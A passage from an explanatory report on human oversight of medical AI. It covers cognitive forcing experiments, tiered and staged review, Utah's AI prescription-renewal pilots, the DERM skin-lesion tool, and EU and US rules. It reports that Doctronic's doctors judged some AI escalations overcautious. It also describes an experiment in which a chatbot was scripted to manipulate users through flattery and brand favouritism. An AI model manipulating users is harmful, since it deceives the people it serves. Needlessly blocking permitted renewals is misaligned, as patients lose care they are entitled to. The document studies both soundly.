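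However, the trial does not isolate the effect of incentives. It did not report left-in-red rates, which prevents a direct comparison with clinicians' responses in March and April. Penda also continued its usual audits, peer review and feedback, and clinicians would still have remembered their recent weeks of coaching.

Some clinicians in the trial's comparison group had presumably used AI Consult during the rollout, since both studies drew on roughly the same hundred or so people. They could also have used the on-request version in 2024. If they had already learned to avoid the mistakes that trigger red alerts, the difference between the trial groups would have been smaller. The trial would then have measured what the alerts added for a workforce that had already learned from them.

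The two studies also differed in their main outcome, which was doctors' assessment of the records in the rollout and what happened to patients in the trial. The trial's results agreed with the rollout's on doctors' assessments. Many minor illnesses improve whatever the clinician prescribes, so a better treatment plan may make no detectable difference to patients within 14 days.

The consultation times are harder to reconcile. Visits with AI Consult were 3.4 minutes longer in the rollout, but in the trial the median visit times were the same, and any increase was probably no more than a minute. Clinicians may have become faster with practice, or spent less time on each alert once nobody was ranking them. The studies may also have timed visits differently.

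The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing AI Consult, but had no part in designing, analysing or reporting the trial. Two authors hold stock options in Penda. The model cost about four cents per patient, and antibiotic spending was about 15 cents per patient lower with the tool. The researchers did not plan that comparison in advance, and it leaves out the cost of building and maintaining the system and of the coaching that Penda had found necessary to get clinicians to act on the alerts.

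## Experiments that make people stop before accepting AI advice

The Kenyan program commented on notes that a clinician had already typed, so the clinician had some view of the patient before an alert appeared. Many other AI tools give their answer first, and people often accept it even when it is wrong, much as the doctors in Biro's simulation sent faulty drafts unedited. Researchers have tried to prevent this by making people stop and think before they accept it.

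A *cognitive forcing function* is a step at the moment of decision that interrupts quick, habitual judgement and pushes a person to reason through the case. Medicine used such steps before AI, such as checklists, diagnostic time-outs and requirements to rule out an alternative diagnosis. With AI advice, a designer can delay the AI's answer, show it only on request, ask for a written reason, or make people record their own decision before they see the answer.

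These forcing functions make it harder to accept the software's advice, whereas most hospital alerts, such as drug alerts, make it harder to go against that advice.

### Swapping ingredients on a plate

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs on 199 American adults recruited online. For each photograph of a meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and then a low-carbohydrate replacement that tasted similar, each from a list of about ten. The researchers chose a task for lay people because clinicians are hard to recruit. They simulated the AI, which let them make it pick the wrong ingredient in exactly a quarter of the scored questions.

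Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, participants had to click a button to see the suggestion, make their own choice before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image. Others had no AI. Each person tried two designs, with 12 scored questions in each.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Suggestion with forcing |
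|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient to remove, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's mistake | | 64% | 48% |
| Got the whole swap right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Got the whole swap right when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Forcing undid a little under half of the damage that wrong suggestions did to the first choice. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer making people wait over making them decide first.

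Overall accuracy did not improve. The published averages imply that when the AI was right, people with forcing picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time, against about 72% for people who saw the suggestion at once. Forcing apparently led people to reject some good advice along with the bad. Good advice was three times as common, so this loss almost cancelled the gain from rejecting bad advice.

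On these figures, forcing improves the first choice only if the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time, and the whole swap only if it is wrong more than about 44% of the time. Both thresholds are rough, because the overall differences behind them could easily be due to chance. The case for forcing on every question weakens as the AI becomes more accurate. If the AI were wrong only 5% of the time and people behaved the same way, forcing on every question would produce about four fewer right first choices per 100.

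### Did people dislike the designs that worked?

Buçinca and colleagues also report a trade-off, in which people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The average ratings, on a five-point scale, show only a mild version of this:

| Statement | Suggestion shown at once | Suggestion with forcing |
|---|---|---|
| "The system was complex" | 2.64 | 2.95 |
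| "I trust this AI's suggestions" (shortened) | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| "I found this task difficult" | 2.86 | 2.84 |

Only the difference in complexity was statistically significant. The stronger claim rests on correlations showing that people who trusted or liked a system less did better when the AI was wrong. This doesn't necessarily mean that good checking is unpleasant, because someone who has just caught the AI in three mistakes has good reason to trust it less.

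The ratings also depended on participants' *need for cognition*, the degree to which someone enjoys effortful thinking. Participants in the upper half on this trait trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the simple ones, while the lower half rated both about the same. Forcing cut the share of the upper half who followed the AI's mistakes from 77% to 57%. In the lower half, the share fell from 50% to 37%, which could be chance. Complaints about a pause are therefore weak evidence that it isn't working, since the group that gained most from this one liked it less.

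Buçinca and colleagues worried that forcing could widen the gap between the two groups. Their results give this some support for the whole swap, because only the upper half clearly improved when the AI was wrong. For the first choice, the two groups had similar gains of 21 and 17 percentage points.

The experiment did not include time as an outcome, a serious omission for anyone who wants to apply it on a ward. The waiting design alone adds half a minute to each decision. A clinician who makes 40 such decisions in a shift would spend 20 minutes waiting, although she could use some of that time to think about the cases.

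### Decisions about mental health emergencies

Buçinca and colleagues expected their results to carry over to experts, who also rely on mental shortcuts. But *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* (2023) noted that nobody had yet explored how cognitive forcing affects psychiatric decisions.

Vejandla and colleagues (Scientific Reports, 2026) have since tried it with 373 participants, who assessed the risk of violence in mental health emergencies using biased AI recommendations. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Watchdog* that three forcing designs did not reduce the bias, particularly among participants with a low need for cognition.

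One possible reason is that thinking longer helps only if the case contains something that exposes the error. A participant in the meal experiment could look at the plate again and see the rice, but a person judging whether a stranger in distress might become violent has little to check the advice against. Bias is even harder to notice when people review one case at a time.

Changing how AI advice is worded may work better than making people pause. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes an online experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. Without AI advice, their decisions were unbiased. When a biased AI told them what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the same kind of AI only flagged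 something about the case, without recommending an action, their decisions stayed unbiased.

Despite their training, the clinicians were swayed by a direct recommendation. The descriptive flag avoided this without requiring anyone to wait, click or write. It may have worked because the person still had to choose an action, which is also why deciding first is supposed to work. Neither experiment tested both rewording and forcing on the same people, so the two do not show that rewording works better. A service could still try rewording first because it takes less staff time. It would need to measure accuracy separately, since an unbiased decision can still be wrong.

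### Questions and written replies

Newer AI tools often produce a step-by-step plan, followed by a long draft. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing functions on such plans with 214 participants doing AI-assisted writing tasks, such as analysing a set of product reviews. Before they could review the draft, one group had to answer short questions about the assumptions behind the plan, and a second had to say how the result would differ if a key step changed. A third group answered both kinds of question, and a fourth answered none.

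Questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and didn't increase mental effort, but participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful. Asking both kinds brought no clear benefit and may have been worse than asking one. A hospital that let staff choose the question for a pop-up could therefore end up with the less effective one, and adding the other might not help. These findings don't come from clinical work, where a reviewer may have 15 seconds for a draft and may not want to answer questions about its assumptions.

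Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested a written reply, the form of forcing closest to the reason boxes in prescribing software. Their 150 participants planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot that the researchers had scripted to steer them, for instance by flattering them or favouring a brand. A separate program watched the conversation and, in some groups, issued a warning when it detected manipulation:

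| What participants got | Followed the steered recommendation |
|---|---|
| No warning | 71.7% |
| A warning at the time | 53.7% |
| A warning at the time, and a request for a written reply | 63.0% |

The plain warning clearly reduced compliance. Compliance with the warning plus a written reply did not differ significantly from compliance with the plain warning or with no warning, so the results don't show that writing a reply made the warning less effective, but they give designers no reason to add it. Two further groups, who learned about manipulation before the conversation, did not clearly resist it better than people who got no warning. Each group had only 30 people, too few to detect small effects.

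Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that composing a reply may take attention away from examining the advice, but they did not measure attention or effort. Another possibility is that people asked to explain themselves start defending what they already planned to do.

Cognitive forcing has had more success on tasks with a definite answer. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments, with 264 and 210 participants, in which people looked for the shortest route through a network or corrected spelling and grammar. Showing only part of the AI's explanation, so that people had to work out the rest, reduced their reliance on its wrong suggestions. However, *Who Does What?*, a 2026 paper on the roles people give to language models, cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse. The difference may depend on how easily people can check an answer once they stop to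 look at it.

### The simulated psychologists in SimClinician

*SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) reports that a confirmation step raised acceptance of AI suggestions by 23%, though the abstract does not make clear whether this means percentage points. The result comes from 480,000 simulations based on 276 recorded clinical interviews. The users were "synthetic psychologists", a set of rules that accept, change or defer the AI's ratings of depression and post-traumatic stress, and no real psychologists took part.

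The program combines the AI's two ratings into a risk score. It gives acceptance a starting weight of 0.7, 0.5 or 0.2, depending on the score, and weights raising or lowering the ratings according to settings chosen by the researchers. After adding random noise, it converts the weights into probabilities and draws an action. If that action is an override whose probability is below the friction setting, the program changes it to an acceptance.

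Suppose a simulated psychologist has an 80% chance of accepting a rating and a 20% chance of lowering it. She accepts 80% of such ratings when the friction setting is 10%, but all of them when it is 25%, because the program then turns every override into an acceptance. More friction can never reduce acceptance under this rule. The rise of 23% therefore results from how the researchers wrote the program and which settings they chose, and is not evidence of how a real psychologist would react to a second click.

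Even with real users, a higher acceptance rate would not show better judgement. Suppose an AI gives 100 ratings, 20 of them wrong, and a psychologist overrides 25. She corrects 15 wrong ratings but wrongly changes 10 correct ones, leaving 85 correct. If a confirmation step stopped all 25 overrides, acceptance would rise from 75% to 100%, but only 80 final ratings would be correct. If it stopped only her 10 mistaken overrides, acceptance would rise to just 85%, but 95 would be correct.

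SimClinician could not distinguish these outcomes from its users' behaviour, because the patient's true condition does not affect their choices. They are as likely to override a correct rating as an incorrect one of the same severity. SimClinician also adds friction to overriding the AI, whereas Buçinca and colleagues added it to accepting the AI's advice. In their experiment, and in the one with the manipulative chatbot, success meant that people accepted bad advice less often.

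Cenacchi and colleagues present the program as a way to test a design before recruiting clinicians. It can click through the real screens and find buttons that fail or pages that load slowly. But a hospital that wants to know whether a confirmation step improves diagnosis must still recruit psychologists and compare their decisions with a reliable diagnosis.

### Fitting AI into the checks on feeding tubes

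Hospitals feed many critically ill patients through a thin tube that runs from the nose to the stomach. If the tube ends up in the airways, using it can kill the patient, so staff may check its position on a chest X-ray. *Challenges for Responsible AI Design and Workflow Integration in Healthcare* (Thieme, Rajamohan and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that about a million of these tubes are used in the UK each year, that up to 3% are misplaced in the airways and that up to 40% of those cause complications. At the upper limits, misplaced tubes would cause complications in about 12,000 patients a year.

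Several AI models can detect a misplaced tube on an X-ray. To find out how a hospital could use one, Thieme and colleagues observed work and interviewed 15 clinical stakeholders, mainly about intensive care at a UK hospital. Patient safety in this setting depends on both speed and caution. A misplaced tube endangers the patient until someone spots it, and a patient whose tube is in the right place has to wait for food or medicine until someone confirms it. A forced wait of even a few minutes could do harm if repeated for every patient.

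Drawing on their interviews, Thieme and colleagues argue that hospitals should make AI part of the safeguards staff already use, rather than treat it as a separate thing that a person must verify. These safeguards include reviewing information, following guidelines and responding to concerns about a patient. Hospitals could, for example, show the AI's reading when someone already stops to look at the X-ray, and so get careful attention without adding another interruption. They would lose some of the benefit if staff saw the AI's reading before looking at the X-ray themselves, which is why the German screening software waited for the radiologist's first read.

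Thieme and colleagues also describe an experiment in which five clinicians reviewed 335 X-rays with and without AI. Their decisions about whether to feed were 69% accurate without AI and 78% accurate with it. The model was very good at recognising tubes in the lungs, so some of the remaining errors may have come from clinicians rejecting sound advice. Others may have involved tubes that were too high or too low. Forcing functions are a remedy for relying on AI too much, but they could increase errors where staff rely on it too little, because they make its advice harder to accept.

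### Friction only on the risky cases

Buçinca and colleagues proposed, as a compromise, a form of tiered review that uses the most effective forcing functions only in the small fraction of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. None of the experiments described here tested this directly by comparing forcing functions on high-risk cases with forcing functions on every case. The German safety net, which rarely makes readers pause, is the nearest example from practice, but researchers compared it with ordinary reading, not with a pause on every scan.

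The figures from the meal experiment give a rough idea of what such a comparison might find. Suppose a flag picks out 80% of the AI's mistakes and 10% of its correct answers, as in the first section's invented example. For 1,000 questions, with the AI wrong on 250 of them:

| Where people have to stop | Pauses | Right first choices |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | 560 |
| On every question | 1,000 | 570 |
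| Only on flagged questions | 275 | About 594 |

Making people pause before accepting only some of the AI's advice works slightly better than making them pause every time, with about a quarter of the pauses. It keeps most of the benefit when the AI is wrong and mostly avoids making people doubt good answers.

The calculation assumes that people react to a rare pause as they do to a constant one. They might react more strongly, because a rare pause suggests that something is wrong. They might also trust unflagged answers more, and so miss more of the 50 mistakes that the flag did not catch. Only an experiment can show which effect is larger. It would need one group with no pauses, one with a pause on every case and one with pauses only on flagged cases. A fourth group should get as many pauses as the third, but on randomly chosen cases, to show whether any benefit came from the flag or just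 from fewer interruptions.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers prefer checking selected AI outputs to checking all of them. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran four workshops in which people with backgrounds in psychology or computer science checked an AI's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases, or on the kinds of answer they had learned the AI graded badly.

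The time limit would have made full checking unpleasant for anyone, and a wrongly graded test is less serious than a wrongly placed tube. Some participants also liked to focus on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. Reviewers who choose their own cases may do so for reasons unrelated to risk, so a service that wants selective checking should not leave the selection entirely to them.

A system could also vary the friction by person. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* considers how to adapt AI support to users and treats need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys thinking, as a particularly relevant difference between them. Buçinca and colleagues suggested stricter forcing for people with a low need for cognition, since those participants did not seem to mind it. In a hospital, that would mean giving staff a personality questionnaire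 and using the results to decide how much to slow each of them down. Staff might well resent this more than any pop-up, and it would be simpler to start by basing the friction on the risk of the case.

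## Taking the reviewer out of the low-risk tier

Tiered review saves the most time when nobody checks the lowest tier. In Germany, Eisemann and colleagues could only calculate what would happen if radiologists left the "normal" breast scans unread. But Utah plans to let an AI system renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval, and some NHS patients in England can leave the skin cancer pathway based only on an AI system's assessment.

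### Prescription renewals in Utah

Doctronic, an American start-up, runs an online AI system that renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. Utah law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, but the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend such rules for a company that wants to test a product. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Both sides signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title.

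A patient proves her identity and uploads a photograph of her pill bottle or its label. The program looks up the prescription in a national pharmacy database. It then asks why she takes the drug and whether it works, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and blood tests. It can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but cannot change the dose or start a new drug. The fee is $4, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

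The program must pass the request to a doctor if the database shows a different dose, the information conflicts, the case falls outside clinical guidelines or the patient may be having complications from the drug. Medical Economics (2026) also lists possible drug interactions. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor. The agreement refers to "predetermined safety thresholds" for complicated cases but gives no values.

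The pilot began with about 190 drugs and excludes controlled substances and injections. The list ranges from vitamin D and hay fever tablets to antidepressants, the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and diabetes drugs that can lower blood sugar dangerously. Medical Economics reports that the pilot leaves out drugs that need regular laboratory monitoring, but the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors usually check with blood tests. The state describes the pilot as excluding addictive drugs, but the original list included a headache tablet containing butalbital, a barbiturate that can cause dependence.

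Utah has since dropped two drugs, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). The Insider's *В штате США Юта ИИ будет выписывать рецепты без надзора человека*, a Russian summary of Associated Press reporting, says one was for irregular heartbeat.

### Checking everything first, then less

In *staged review*, people check every output at first and check fewer as evidence of safety accumulates. Utah uses it for Doctronic and for a newer pilot by Nolla Health, whose app prescribes eight acne creams and gels without a doctor writing the prescription:

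| What the doctor does | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews every prescription before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Reviews every prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| Reviews a monthly sample | 5% to 10% | At least 10% |

Published accounts of the Doctronic stages differ. Becker's reports that doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. The agreement lists at least nine classes, so this rule would require at least 2,250 reviews. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the middle stage as a 10% sample, but the agreement requires doctors to review every case.

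A doctor who reviews a prescription afterwards can cancel it or call the patient, but the patient may already have taken the tablets. Poursoltan and colleagues therefore recommend measuring whether reviewers find errors while someone can still correct them. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce promises that doctors will review these renewals soon after the program issues them, but the agreement sets no deadline.

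The agreement also sets no score that would justify less checking, though it lists measures such as how often doctors agree with the AI. Officials say Doctronic must first demonstrate "consistent safety", which leaves the officials a lot of discretion. HealthDay reports that two other new pilots, one for prescription renewals and one for pelvic floor therapy, need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight.

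### The first five months

In August 2026, Doctronic's doctors were still approving every renewal before it went out. Fierce Healthcare reports results from the first five months as percentages, which work out as follows for every 1,000 requests:

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| The AI recommended renewal | 720 |
| The first doctor agreed | 655 |
| The first doctor wanted more information, but a second doctor approved the renewal | About 43 |
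| Neither doctor approved the renewal | About 22 |
| The AI passed the case to a doctor | 280 |
| The doctor considered this overcautious | 87 |

Either the first or the second doctor therefore considered 97% of the recommended renewals appropriate. But the second doctor reviewed only the cases the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the AI's score but not lower it. If second doctors had also reviewed the 655 approved renewals, they would probably have questioned some of them.

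The doctors worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review. They also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem that the AI had not asked about and the patient had not mentioned. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether to require access to patients' existing health records, weighing the advantages against the fact that doctors often have little information when they renew prescriptions.

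According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, nobody had reported a serious safety incident after about three months. Doctronic rated the risk in its disagreements with doctors as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers found weaknesses when they deliberately tried to misuse the system. The office did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

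If these rates continued into the last stage, doctors would handle 280 escalated cases for every 1,000 requests and audit 36 to 72 of the 720 renewals. They would review about two-thirds fewer cases than now, but the remaining cases would be harder and take longer. Poursoltan and colleagues recommend measuring this remaining work, which a count of automated renewals does not include.

Doctronic could make its AI less cautious. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. But the newly approved requests would probably not be exactly the 87 on which the AI was overcautious, and some could be unsafe. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the state's AI office calls overcaution appropriate in a new system and says it is in no hurry to reduce it.

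### What 250 cases without a serious error can prove

Suppose doctors review 250 renewals and find no serious errors. If the true rate of serious error is *p*, the chance that 250 independent cases contain none is (1 − *p*)<sup>250</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>250</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/250</sup>, or about 1.2%.

If doctors find no serious errors in 250 renewals, dividing three by 250 gives an approximate 95% upper limit of 1.2% on the error rate. At that rate, 10,000 unreviewed renewals would contain about 120 serious errors. The actual number could be zero, but 250 clean cases cannot rule out 120. At a rate of 0.5%, 10,000 renewals would contain about 50 serious errors, and doctors would still have a 29% chance of finding none in the first 250.

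| Cases reviewed, none with a serious error | 95% upper bound | Possible serious errors in 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla before the first relaxation) | 3.0% | About 300 |
| 250 (Doctronic before the first relaxation) | 1.2% | About 120 |
| 500 (Nolla before sampling begins) | 0.6% | About 60 |
| 1,250 (Doctronic before sampling begins) | 0.24% | About 24 |

This assumes that the reviewers notice every serious error. If they noticed only a third, roughly the share of errors that doctors caught in Biro's simulation, the upper bound after 250 cases would be about 3.6%, or about 360 serious errors in 10,000 cases.

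It also assumes that later cases resemble the first 250. If only ten of those patients took a blood thinner, ten clean cases would leave an upper bound of 26% for blood thinners. Doctors could find no errors in the other 240 renewals, all for safer drugs, and still know little about renewals of the drugs most likely to kill a patient. A better scheme would count clean cases separately for each group of drugs and relax the checks on vitamin D long before those on apixaban.

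### Why random audits are still needed

Once doctors stop reviewing every renewal, they see mainly the cases that the AI escalates or that someone complains about. These cases don't show how often the AI wrongly approves a renewal. A patient with a slow internal bleed, for example, may not connect it with a renewal three weeks earlier. A random sample of renewals gives a fair estimate of the error rate if auditors check each one thoroughly.

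Audits protect few patients directly. If 10,000 unreviewed renewals contained 20 serious errors, a 5% audit would find one on average, and none about 36% of the time. A 10% audit would find two on average, and none about 12% of the time.

Audits are better at detecting a sharp rise in errors, for example after a software update. If the error rate rose from 0.2% to 2%, an audit of 500 renewals would almost certainly reveal it. But a service that audited 5% of its 1,000 monthly renewals would check only 50, and even at a 2% error rate there would be a 36% chance that none of the 50 contained an error. A small service therefore needs a minimum number of audits as well as a percentage. It could also audit the riskier drugs more heavily, as long as it still chose cases at random within each group.

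The audit results need to have consequences. A service could decide in advance how many errors, or what kind, would bring back full review. The Utah agreement lets the state end the pilot at any time, but it has no such automatic rule.

### Discharging patients with DERM

DERM, made by the London company Skin Analytics, assesses skin lesions in patients whom GPs have urgently referred for suspected cancer. A staff member photographs the lesion through a magnifying lens attached to a smartphone, and DERM classifies it. If DERM finds a possible cancer, a dermatologist reviews the case. If DERM classifies the lesion as benign and the patient has no other worrying lesions, the service can discharge the patient immediately or first have a dermatologist check the photographs, which is called the *second read*.

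NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments and technology, published an early value assessment of DERM in 2025. These assessments are provisional verdicts on promising products with limited evidence. NICE allowed services to use DERM for three years while collecting more data. Early evidence suggested that DERM was about as accurate as dermatologists assessing photographs remotely, and that using it without a second read could roughly halve referrals to dermatologists. NICE also wanted better evidence about patients with black or brown skin. Skin cancer is rarer in these patients, so a service could review thousands of cases without learning much about how often DERM misses cancer in this group.

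An invented example shows what a second read might add. DERM assesses 1,000 patients and classifies 450 as having benign lesions, but two of them have cancer. A dermatologist spends two minutes on each of the 450, spots one of the two cancers and wrongly suspects a tenth of the harmless lesions:

| | Without a second read | With a second read |
|---|---|---|
| Cases a dermatologist assesses | 550 | 1,000 |
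| Extra reading time | None | 15 hours |
| Patients with cancer discharged | 2 | 1 |
| Patients with harmless lesions called back | None | 45 |

The second read finds one cancer in 15 hours, but 45 people have an unnecessary appointment. If that cancer is a melanoma, finding it early could save a life. However, spending the same 15 hours on the patients still waiting might find more cancers. Automation bias could also reduce the number of cancers the second read finds.

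A second read also reveals some of DERM's mistakes. Without it, a missed melanoma may be discovered only when the patient returns months later, perhaps at another hospital. A service that stops second reads therefore needs random audits, and should also check cancer records for patients it has discharged.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act treats most AI medical devices as high-risk. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The oversight measures must suit the risk, the setting and how independently the system acts.

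Article 14 does not generally require a person to check each output. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, however, at least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. The lawmakers could have required a check on every output of medical AI too, but did not. *Balancing Innovation and Control* goes further than the law and recommends that clinicians verify AI outputs in high-stakes work such as diagnosis, triage and treatment decisions.

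These duties do not apply yet. A July 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date covers uses that the Act lists individually, including emergency patient triage, and the later one covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they do not rely mainly on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept this condition when it revised its guidance in January 2026. The software must make this review possible, but the condition does not require doctors to check every recommendation. The FDA can regulate software that fails the condition as a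 device, but failing it does not make the software illegal. The agency has authorised devices that work without a clinician's interpretation, including one that detects diabetic eye disease.

The exemption covers advice to clinicians, so it does not obviously fit a system that questions patients and renews their prescriptions itself. Even so, the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in Utah, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The exemption also excludes software that analyses medical images, such as DERM.

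A duty to enable oversight is therefore different from a duty to check each output. A service that leaves most prescriptions unread could still meet the duty to enable oversight if it audits a sample, watches for faults and can stop the system at once.

Utah also allows a doctor to be the named prescriber on a renewal without checking it. The state agreed not to discipline doctors merely for being named on renewals that rely on Doctronic's AI, provided they do not deal directly with the patient. Injured patients can still sue the company, which has malpractice insurance, but Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar quoted by TechTarget, finds the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability.

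### The doctors' objections and the case for access

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. They had learned of the agreement only after it took effect. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because the doctor has to reconsider the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and make sure the drug still works. The board's chair, Alan Smith, feared that nothing would happen "until we have some deaths", according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the pilot's oversight board had five AI specialists and no doctors.

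The state refused to suspend the pilot because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That answers the objection to the current stage but not to later ones. The American College of Physicians urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence shows that they are safe, effective and fair. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, told the Los Angeles Times that AI tools that practise medicine alone must meet the same high standards as people, and that he doubts they can.

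The main reply is that patients are also harmed when they cannot get a prescription. Doctronic says in its proposal that all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas. Medical Economics quotes an example in which someone runs out of blood pressure pills, waits three weeks for an appointment and skips doses, which raises the risk of a stroke. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, attributes 125,000 preventable American deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines, and about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions. Even if those figures are right, the 30% includes patients who cannot afford the drug, and easier renewals would not help them much.

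Doctors make mistakes too, and many renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. The AI may well ask more questions than a hurried doctor would. A fair test would therefore compare the AI with ordinary renewals, including those that come too late. Nobody has published that comparison for Doctronic. The company's best-known result comes from its own study of urgent care, in which its treatment plans matched doctors' in 99.2% of 500 cases.

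Improving access is a clearer argument for online renewal than for removing the doctor. Patients in Utah can already apply at any hour, and a doctor approves the renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. Removing that check would improve access only if doctors could not keep up with the requests or if paying them made the service too expensive. The cost problem seems plausible, since a renewal is $4 and Doctronic charges $39 for a video visit. But that would justify ending the check for the safest drugs first, rather than for all 190 at once.

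Utah has changed how it works with doctors. Its AI office has set up a joint working group with the licensing board. Nolla met the board before the state approved its acne pilot, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee reviews of the pilot's prescriptions.
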